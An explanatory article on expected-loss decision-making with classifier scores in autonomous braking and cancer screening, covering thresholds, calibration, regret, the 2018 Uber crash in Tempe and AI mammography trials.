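# Expected-loss decisions under adversarial misclassification in autonomous driving and medical AI

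## From a classifier's score to a decision

A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that takes an input such as a camera frame or an X-ray image and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" or "malignant" and "benign". Cars and clinics use these probabilities to choose actions. Under expected-loss decision theory, the standard account of how to choose, the loss from each possible error is weighted by its probability, and the best action is the one with the lowest average loss. Adversarial misclassification occurs when someone deliberately alters the input so that the classifier returns a wrong class or a misleading probability. If a score determines whether a car brakes or a patient has a biopsy, anyone who can change the score may also be able to change the action.

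Decisions in autonomous driving and medical AI have the same structure. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes it as a hidden state (whether the tumour is malignant), an observation that depends on the state (the scan), an action, and a utility that depends on the state and the action. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed. The score is not part of the loss and matters only because it affects the action. A patient with cancer whom the clinic sends home suffers the same harm whether the score was 1% or 40%.

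*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) describes an emergency-braking algorithm that takes each pedestrian's position and velocity, predicts a path, and computes a collision probability, which is the share of predicted pedestrian positions that overlap the car's future positions. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the algorithm checks a second measure of risk and triggers an emergency stop if that measure exceeds 0.99. The scores don't determine these cut-offs, so an engineer has to choose them, and the choice implies a judgement about losses even if nobody writes them down.

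### The loss matrix and the threshold

A loss matrix is a table giving the loss from each action in each true state. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the treatment that most later work in machine learning follows. The expected loss of an action is the sum, over the possible states, of the probability of the state given the input times the loss from the action in that state. The rule is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss.

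Two simple examples show how the rule works. Their losses are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of the actual harm from missing a tumour or hitting a pedestrian.

| Example | Action | Loss if cancer or pedestrian is present | Loss if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Biopsy | 0 | 1 |
| Tumour | Discharge | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | Brake | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |

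Write C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative), C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and p for the probability that the cancer or the pedestrian is there. Correct decisions cost nothing. The protective action, biopsy or braking, goes wrong only when there is nothing to protect against, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. The other action goes wrong only when there is, so its expected loss is p × C_FN. The protective action is cheaper when

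(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This t* is the decision threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in the same form and credits Elkan. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, in the tumour example and 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, in the pedestrian example. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a clinic that counted a miss as 100 and a needless biopsy as 2 would use the same threshold.

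The zeros in the matrix are a choice of baseline, so a correct decision can have a loss of zero even though a biopsy is unpleasant for a patient who has cancer. The decision depends only on how much worse the wrong action is than the right one in the same true state, so subtracting the right action's loss from both entries for that state doesn't change which action is best. The 50 is therefore the extra harm of sending a cancer patient home, beyond what that patient goes through when the clinic finds the cancer.

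Losses that are set to zero for every correct decision can be used to compare two decision rules on the same patients, but not to compare one clinic's patients with another's. An example from Elkan shows why. A matrix published with a German credit dataset assigns a bank a loss of 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan compares a group of four customers, one from each cell of the matrix, with four customers who all receive loans and repay them. The bank's earnings differ by 8 between the two groups, but the matrix gives a difference of 6. Elkan calls the matrix erroneous for that reason, though it still yields the right threshold for any single loan.

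### When the most probable label is the wrong basis for action

Expected losses in the tumour example, at several probabilities of cancer, are as follows.

| Probability of cancer | Loss from discharge | Loss from biopsy | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | Discharge |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | Biopsy |
| 4% | 2.00 | 0.96 | Biopsy |
| 5% | 2.50 | 0.95 | Biopsy |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0.50 | Biopsy |

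The lesion with a 5% chance of being malignant is most likely benign, but the clinic should still biopsy it. Over 100 such lesions, a biopsy for everyone means 95 needless procedures and a loss of 95, while discharging everyone means five missed cancers and a loss of 250. Similarly, a car whose classifier gives a 0.2% chance of a pedestrian should brake, even though "no pedestrian" is right 998 times in 1,000. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

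Radiologists already work this way. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) sorts breast findings by likelihood of malignancy. It recommends tissue diagnosis above 2%, and a repeat examination in six months or continued surveillance at 2% or below. Category 4A covers findings with a likelihood above 2% and up to 10%, so the form recommends tissue diagnosis even though at least nine in ten of these findings are benign. In the formula, a 2% cut-off corresponds to a miss being 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy, which is close to the ratio in the tumour example. The comparison is approximate because the college's alternative to biopsy is follow-up, which gives a second chance to catch the cancer.

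An algorithm that optimises accuracy uses none of this information. As Elkan notes, standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which is right only when both errors carry the same loss. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, criticise another shortcut with the same defect, which is to pick the threshold that maximises the Youden index (the share of cancers caught plus the share of benign cases cleared, minus one). This treats the two shares as equally important and implicitly sets the best threshold at the prevalence of the disease. In their data on ovarian tumours, the prevalence was 49%, but the threshold clinicians often recommend for advanced surgery is 10%.

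Elkan advises training the classifier on the data as given, then using the decision threshold to account for costs. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that such methods don't require retraining the model when the costs change.

The formula covers a single choice between two actions, but the braking algorithm described earlier decides again every 0.2 seconds, so if it holds off now, it can still brake a moment later. Its threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't imply that a collision is weighted no more heavily than a needless stop. A car also has more than two options. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner for cases where a detected vehicle may be a phantom and is still far enough away that the car doesn't need to evade it immediately. The planner weights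 the cost terms of two manoeuvres, using the probability that the object exists and the detector's error rates, to find a motion between them that avoids harsh braking. It still averages over what might be true, but a single threshold no longer describes the result.

### What the probabilities have to mean

The threshold is only as reliable as the scores it is applied to. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 4% of the cases it scores at 4% are positive. Perez-Lebel and colleagues express this with a calibration curve c(p), the actual rate of positives among inputs that receive score p. Calibration then means that c(p) = p for every score the classifier gives.

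Simeone proves that an agent who has only a calibrated score can do no better than to act on it as if it were the true probability. But the resulting decisions can still be poor, because calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose 4% of a clinic's patients have cancer, and a model returns 4% for every patient, whatever the scan shows. The model is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 2% it sends every patient to biopsy, at an average loss of 0.96. A model that perfectly separated patients with cancer from those without it would reduce the loss to zero. A model can also rank patients well but give the wrong probabilities, which causes losses of its own.

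Calibration is hard to check when the decision threshold is low. If a calibrated classifier scores 1,000 road scenes at 0.1%, one of them on average will contain a pedestrian, but chance alone will often produce none or two. An engineer needs many thousands of such scenes to tell whether a score of 0.1% corresponds to a true probability of 0.1% or 0.2%, and a difference of that size can change the decision in the pedestrian example.

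Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with a perfect model. For example, two lesions may look identical on a scan when only one is malignant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for instance because its training data contained few tumours of a rare type, and more data or a better model can reduce it. A score of 4% does not show how much of each kind is present. The split does not change the immediate choice under an expected-loss rule, because an agent who averages over all the plausible models acts on the single resulting probability. It does matter for what to do next, because telling apart two lesions that look identical on the scan takes a different test, not more training examples.

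Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" incoherently. They cite work that measures epistemic uncertainty by density, by information and by variance, which are different quantities and need not agree. They propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action.

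In the tumour example, the lower of the two losses is 0.50 for a lesion at 1%, rises to about 0.98 at the threshold, and falls back to 0.50 for a lesion at 50%. Entropy, a common general-purpose measure of uncertainty, is highest at 50%. For this clinic, though, a lesion at 50% is easy to decide, and the hard cases lie near 2%.

### Evasion attacks and the threat model

An evasion attack deliberately changes an input at the time of use to make the model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training process. Evasion leaves the model unchanged. The altered input is often so close to the original that a person still recognises it correctly.

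Before judging whether a system withstands such attacks, one must specify a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can alter.

Vassilev and colleagues class evasion as a violation of integrity because the attacker makes the system work against its purpose. A loss matrix can describe the attacker's goal more precisely. In the tumour example, an attacker who causes misses inflicts a loss of 50 per miss, while one who causes false alarms inflicts a loss of 1 per false alarm but may be able to affect far more patients.

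An attacker at the roadside can alter a sign by putting stickers on it, but the pattern must still fool the classifier when the distance, angle and light change. An attacker with access to a hospital's image files could alter individual pixels.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption that researchers make to test a system against the worst case. Limiting an attacker's knowledge protects a system less than one might hope, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Real attackers may not need optimisation at all. The taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in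 which 100 of the 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain were adversarial. Their makers had mostly used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### Why an attack undermines learned probabilities

A learned probability summarizes past cases and applies to a new case if that case comes from the same population. Elkan calls this one of the most fundamental assumptions of almost all machine-learning research. Some failures of this assumption can be corrected. Suppose a model is trained at a specialist hospital where half of all lesions are malignant, then used at a screening clinic where 1% are. If malignant lesions look the same in both places, and benign ones do too, a theorem of Elkan's converts the old probability into the new one. The conversion multiplies the model's odds by the clinic's odds of malignancy and divides by the hospital's. A score of 20%, or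 odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 1 to 396, or about 0.25%, and the right action changes from biopsy to discharge.

Simeone calls this kind of change, in which states become more or less common, a task deviation. In an evidence deviation, such as one caused by fog, the same state produces different observations, and Elkan's correction no longer applies. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of object detectors under changed conditions. In one, a detector trained on one set of driving images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects at its chosen threshold. In the other, recalibration improved the detector's confidence scores in fog, but fog still made it worse at locating objects. In both studies, the thresholds were set on data resembling the training set, so they could not guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

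An evasion attack is also an evidence deviation, one that an attacker selects for its effect on the score. Engineers can collect foggy images and measure how often the detector fails on them, but the frequency and form of an attack depend on the attacker's choices, which may change as soon as the defence does.

An attacker may not need to change the label to change the decision. If a classifier gives a malignant lesion a 4% probability of malignancy, its most probable class is already "benign". Lowering that probability to 1% keeps the label the same but changes the decision from biopsy to discharge.

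Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients whom a calibrated classifier scores at 1%, so 10 of them have cancer. Discharging them all gives a loss of 500 and biopsying them all gives a loss of 990, so discharge is the right decision. Now suppose an attacker alters the scans of 20 more patients with cancer so that they also score 1%. The group then has 1,020 patients, 30 of whom have cancer, a rate of nearly 3%. Discharging them all now gives a loss of 1,500, while biopsying them all still gives 990. But the clinic sees only the scores, and the decision threshold and the loss assigned to each error have not changed, so it sends all 1,020 patients home.

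## What missed pedestrians and missed tumours cost

The losses used so far, 50 for a missed cancer and 1,000 for a missed pedestrian, are round numbers, and a real clinic or carmaker has to estimate its own. In medicine, the disease and its treatment largely determine the harm of a miss, but it is hard to weigh that harm against the harm of needless procedures. On the road, the harm of a miss can change within a second, because it depends on whether the car still has room to stop.

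### Stopping distance and the cost of waiting

A car is travelling towards a pedestrian at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g). Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres. If it starts braking d metres from the pedestrian, where d is less than 28.6, it hits them at √(400 − 14d) metres per second. This assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the pedestrian stays in the car's path.

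| Distance when braking starts | Time to impact without braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.0 s | Stops 11 m short |
| 28 m | 1.4 s | Impact at 6 mph |
| 24 m | 1.2 s | Impact at 18 mph |
| 20 m | 1.0 s | Impact at 25 mph |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | Impact at 36 mph |

A missed detection at 40 metres does little harm if the car detects the pedestrian soon afterwards. The braking algorithm described earlier decides every 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres. If it misses the pedestrian at 40 metres and detects them at 36, it still stops in time by braking slightly harder. The same error at 28 metres raises the impact speed from 6 mph to 18 mph.

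The loss from driving on therefore has to change with distance and speed. While the car has room to stop, driving on means waiting 0.2 seconds and looking again, so the loss is small. Near the stopping distance, driving on risks a collision, so the decision threshold should be much lower. A car that uses one threshold at every distance will either brake for false detections far ahead or wait too long for pedestrians nearby. Halving the speed to 10 metres per second cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, or 7.1 metres, and leaves far more time to correct an error.

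Repeated decisions protect a pedestrian only if the errors don't persist. If errors were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in one frame out of ten would miss five frames in a row only once in 100,000. But consecutive frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever caused one miss is likely to cause the next.

### The cost of braking for nothing

A car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. According to the report, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the preceding year and a half. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Those counts don't show how many of the collisions followed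 needless braking.

Heavy vehicles have the same problem. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, according to Land Line's trucking-press article *NHTSA* (2026). The agency had received 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Truckers have also told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a curve, can set off the brakes.

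The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes and on what is behind it. From 80 metres away, the car in the example can stop by decelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared, about a third of what its brakes can deliver. Earlier detection makes misses rarer and also makes false alarms less harmful, because the car can brake gently while it gathers more evidence.

### The crash in Tempe

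On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo running Uber's developmental driving software, was travelling at about 45 mph with a human operator at the wheel. Nobody had tampered with the car's input. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her from then on.

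| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
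| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions. It usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it assumed that an object classed as "other" was stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions, so each change erased the evidence that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road.

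The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding the collision now required braking beyond the software's limits, which were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

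When the second was up, impact was 0.2 seconds away. The software used maximum braking only when it could still prevent a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. For about five of the last six seconds, the operator had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

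The classifier never correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. But a car shouldn't hit a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object either, and the car's sensors tracked her until the crash. The changing labels were dangerous because the path prediction depended heavily on them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes.

The software also did not allow for people intending to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they met people crossing this way. If a model gives a state zero probability, the loss attached to that state does not affect the action, because a loss of 1,000 multiplied by zero is zero.

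Other failures were in the decision logic. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, which treated an impact at 39 mph as no worse than one at 18 mph. The one-second delay made sense only if the operator was almost certain to step in, but she had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down at the console.

Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up. In the stopping-distance example, full braking from 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds away, reduces the impact speed to 18 mph. With Uber's limit, the impact speed is about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved fairly little. After the crash, Uber also quadrupled the limit, which lowers the impact speed in the example to about 24 mph.

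Under the old limits, the car in the example needs 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct path prediction at 2.5 seconds, when the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle in the next lane, would have been early enough. Better prediction could have prevented the crash even under those limits, whereas better braking logic at 1.2 seconds could mainly have made it less severe.

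Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber found in its own simulations that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and prevented the crash. Both companies have an interest in the results, but independent track tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, support Volvo's.

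The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, a much easier setting than the road in Tempe.

### Decision curve analysis

Few doctors could say whether a missed cancer is 20 or 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy. It is easier to say how high a patient's risk must be before a biopsy is worthwhile. In decision curve analysis, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, this decision threshold is called the threshold probability. The method uses it to calculate how many times worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy.

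*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which is a risk threshold of 10%. At that risk, nine men have a needless biopsy for every one whose cancer the doctor finds, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. A threshold of 20% means four needless biopsies per cancer found, and the tumour example's threshold of 1/51 means 50.

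Missing a disease does more harm when its treatment is more effective, so the threshold for treating it is lower. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the patient's risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug reduces the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

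Net benefit measures how well a test performs at a given threshold. With n patients and a threshold of p_t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

The last factor converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer.

Vickers and colleagues suppose that 10% of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test have high-grade cancer, and that a second test catches 40% of those cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the second test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 needless biopsies. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.090 / 9 = 0.030, equivalent to finding 30 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies. The table compares the second test with a biopsy for everyone. Doing no biopsies always has a net benefit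 of zero.

| Threshold | Needless biopsies accepted per cancer found | Net benefit of using the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/51 (about 2%) | 50 | 0.038 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 |

The test is the same in every row, but its usefulness depends on how many needless biopsies someone would accept per cancer. Because the test misses 60 of the 100 cancers, anyone who would accept more than about 13 should biopsy everyone instead. For someone who would accept nine, the test is clearly worthwhile.

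Net benefit and expected loss always rank decision rules in the same order on the same patients. In the tumour example, the test produces 60 misses and 90 false alarms per 1,000 men. With a miss weighted 50 and a false alarm weighted 1, the loss is 60 × 50 + 90 = 3,090, or 3.09 per man. Dividing 3.09 by 50 and subtracting the result from the prevalence of 0.100 gives a net benefit of 0.038. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the general relationship.

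They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers, appearing in more than half of the papers. In prostate screening, accuracy would give a miss that can lead to death no more weight than a false alarm that can lead to unnecessary treatment and erectile dysfunction.

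### Missed cancers and false recalls with AI

The best recent figures come from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and decided whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interval cancers are those found after a clear screening result and before the next round. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, about 1.5% of the women without cancer had a false recall, meaning the clinic called them back for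 further tests.

AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). False recalls were equally common, so they don't affect the comparison. If every extra detection counts as a miss avoided, and a miss is assigned a loss of 50, AI reduced the loss by 1.4 × 50 = 70 per 1,000 women. If only the fall in interval cancers (those that surface between screening rounds) counts, the reduction is 0.21 × 50 = 10.5. Many of the extra cancers evidently would not have surfaced before the next round. The benefit therefore depends on how many of them would have done harm later, and whoever fills in the loss matrix has to decide which undetected cancers count as misses.

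An interval cancer isn't always a reading error either. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37. They found none in the other 82, even in hindsight, so a better reader of the same images might not have helped those women.

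A British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), found a larger gap in sensitivity when it tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity, the share of healthy women it cleared, was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the reader. Both sensitivities are lower than in the Swedish trial, partly because a longer follow-up counts more later cancers as misses. Per 1,000 women, the system found about 1.8 more cancers than the first reader and flagged about nine more healthy women, or roughly five extra false alarms per extra cancer. Even a doctor who would accept only nine false alarms per extra cancer would prefer the system. However, when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the new images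 differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) found no consistent effect of AI on recalls across six studies. Recalls fell by about a fifth in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where each programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements between readers, rather than to the algorithm.

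### Who sets the costs and who bears them

Screening programmes rarely publish a loss matrix, but their behaviour implies one. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 Dutch radiologists, during their normal work, score how suspicious each mammogram looked, and used the scores to estimate the effect of a stricter or looser threshold. On average, each radiologist recommended recalling 2.26% of women. Raising that rate by half a percentage point would add five recalls and find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 35 false recalls per extra cancer. Lowering it by the same amount would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 18 false recalls avoided.

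The current rate therefore suits someone who thinks a missed cancer is between about 18 and 35 times as bad as a false recall. The radiologists should recall more women if the ratio is 50, as in the tumour example, and fewer if it is nine. Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the Dutch rate seems optimal because the gain in cancers found levels off there, but the optimal rate also depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false recall.

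Other countries appear to make different judgements. The Dutch target is a recall rate below 2.5%. British guidelines allow up to 7% at a woman's first screening and 3% at later ones. One American study put the best rate at 7–9%, and another put it at 12–14%. Some of this variation reflects differences in how often women attend screening and how common cancer is among them, so disagreement about how harmful each kind of error is can't explain all of it.

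Sometimes the AI's developer chooses the threshold. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centres to fit the threshold to that centre's recall rate, and said it would do the same before any clinical use. This keeps the workload familiar, but it also preserves whatever balance the centre already had between missed tumours and unnecessary recalls.

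*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme in which clinicians choose the alert threshold themselves, after seeing how many alerts each option would produce and how many would be correct. One option is to allow up to three alerts per true case. That ratio is an average over all alerts, whereas a decision threshold sets the lowest risk that triggers one. A team whose alerts are right one time in three may therefore be acting on some patients whose risk is far below a third.

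Patients bear the harm of both errors, and different patients weigh them differently. Vickers and colleagues contrast a younger patient who has school-age children and wants to find any lethal cancer early with an older one who would rather avoid an invasive procedure. If a classifier estimates the same 5% risk of cancer for two patients, one who would accept 50 needless biopsies to find one cancer should have the biopsy, and one who would accept only nine should not.

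Pedestrians have no such conversation with carmakers. Passengers feel most of the needless braking, but a missed detection mostly harms people outside the car. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites two anonymous Uber sources who claimed that the company had made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also cites reporting that Uber was hurrying to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of 2018. The anonymous claim is weak evidence on its own, but Uber's stated reason for the one-second delay also included avoiding false alarms.

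Regulators can set a minimum standard for automatic braking to protect pedestrians. A US rule from 2024 requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, in daylight and darkness. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), NHTSA estimated that the rule as a whole would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' trade association, said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The rule also covers false alarms. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems, lists two tests in which the car must not brake for a steel plate on the road or for vehicles standing on either side of its path, though a car that passes both could still brake for other false alarms, such as a shadow.

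In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current systems struggled at high speed and in low light in the agency's tests, and that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* (2026) reports that the agency might reconsider the requirement if evidence shows that unexpected braking is a significant danger. The dispute is partly about how often the systems fail and partly about how much a false alarm matters, and better test data can resolve only the first question.

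People who disagree about how bad each kind of error is can still agree on which classifier to use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's loss over the range of thresholds that experts consider plausible, such as 5% to 20%, rather than calculating it at a single threshold. In the prostate example, the second test is better than doing a biopsy on everyone or on no one at any threshold between about 7% and 31%, so two doctors with thresholds of 10% and 20% should both use it. But if a more detailed model estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 15%, the doctor with the 10% threshold should recommend a biopsy and the other should not.

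## How miscalibrated probabilities raise the loss

Even if a clinic has settled how bad each error is, it can choose the wrong action when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the classifier gives each patient in a group a 1% probability of cancer, but 4% of them have it. With the losses from the tumour example, 50 for a missed cancer and 1 for a needless biopsy, the biopsy threshold is about 2%, so the clinic discharges them all. Its average loss is 0.04 × 50 = 2.00 per patient. Performing a biopsy on everyone would have reduced the average loss to 0.96. The difference of 1.04 per patient is the clinic's regret, the extra expected loss from acting on an imperfect probability instead of a better one.

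Many wrong probabilities cause no regret because they don't change the decision. If the classifier gives each patient in a group a 10% probability of cancer when 40% of the group have it, the estimate is off by 30 percentage points, but the clinic would do a biopsy at either probability, so the error adds no loss.

### When a wrong probability changes the action

Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive the regret for any choice between two actions. With c(p) again standing for the true rate of cancer among patients scored p, discharging those patients costs c(p) × C_FN each on average, and a biopsy costs (1 − c(p)) × C_FP. The first minus the second is

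(C_FP + C_FN) × (c(p) − t*),

where t* is the decision threshold. This is what the clinic loses by discharging a group that it should have sent to biopsy. If it does needless biopsies on a group below the threshold, it loses the same expression with the sign reversed. The regret is therefore

(C_FP + C_FN) × |c(p) − t*| if p and c(p) lie on opposite sides of t*, and 0 otherwise.

The score affects the clinic's regret only by falling above or below the threshold t*. In the tumour example, C_FP + C_FN is 51 and t* is 1/51, or about 1.96%. If the true rate is 4%, scores of 0.1% and 1.9% cause the same regret because both are below t*.

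| Score | True rate | Action taken | Better action | Regret per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | Discharge | Discharge | 0 |
| 1% | 4% | Discharge | Biopsy | 1.04 |
| 1% | 20% | Discharge | Biopsy | 9.20 |
| 4% | 1% | Biopsy | Discharge | 0.49 |
| 10% | 40% | Biopsy | Biopsy | 0 |

Underestimates can raise the loss far more than overestimates. An overestimate can add at most 1 per patient to the clinic's loss, because the worst result is a biopsy for someone who certainly has no cancer. An underestimate can add up to 50. In the pedestrian example, the limits are 1 for an overestimate and 1,000 for an underestimate. An engineer with time to check only part of the range should therefore start with the scores below the threshold, even though errors there are the hardest to detect.

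A classifier's overall regret is the average of its regret at each score, weighted by how many patients receive that score. If 5% of the clinic's patients receive a score of 1% when their true rate is 4%, and the other scores lead to the right actions, the average regret is about 0.05 per patient.

### Patients with different risks and the same score

Acting on a calibrated score can also cause regret. Suppose a classifier scores a group at 4% and 4% of them have cancer, but half the group has a risk of 1% and the other half a risk of 7%. The two halves might differ in family history, which the classifier can't use if its only input is the scan. The clinic sends everyone to biopsy at an average loss of 0.96. If it could tell the halves apart, it would discharge the first at a loss of 0.50 and biopsy the second at a loss of 0.93, an average of about 0.72. Being unable to distinguish them therefore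 raises the average loss by about 0.25 per patient.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this problem by the grouping loss, the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score. Recalibration can't remove it, because recalibration gives every case with the same score the same corrected score. Both halves of the group start at 4%, so they still share a score afterward. Calibrated scores already allow the best decisions possible from the scores alone, so the clinic can do better only by going back to the scan or collecting more information about the patient.

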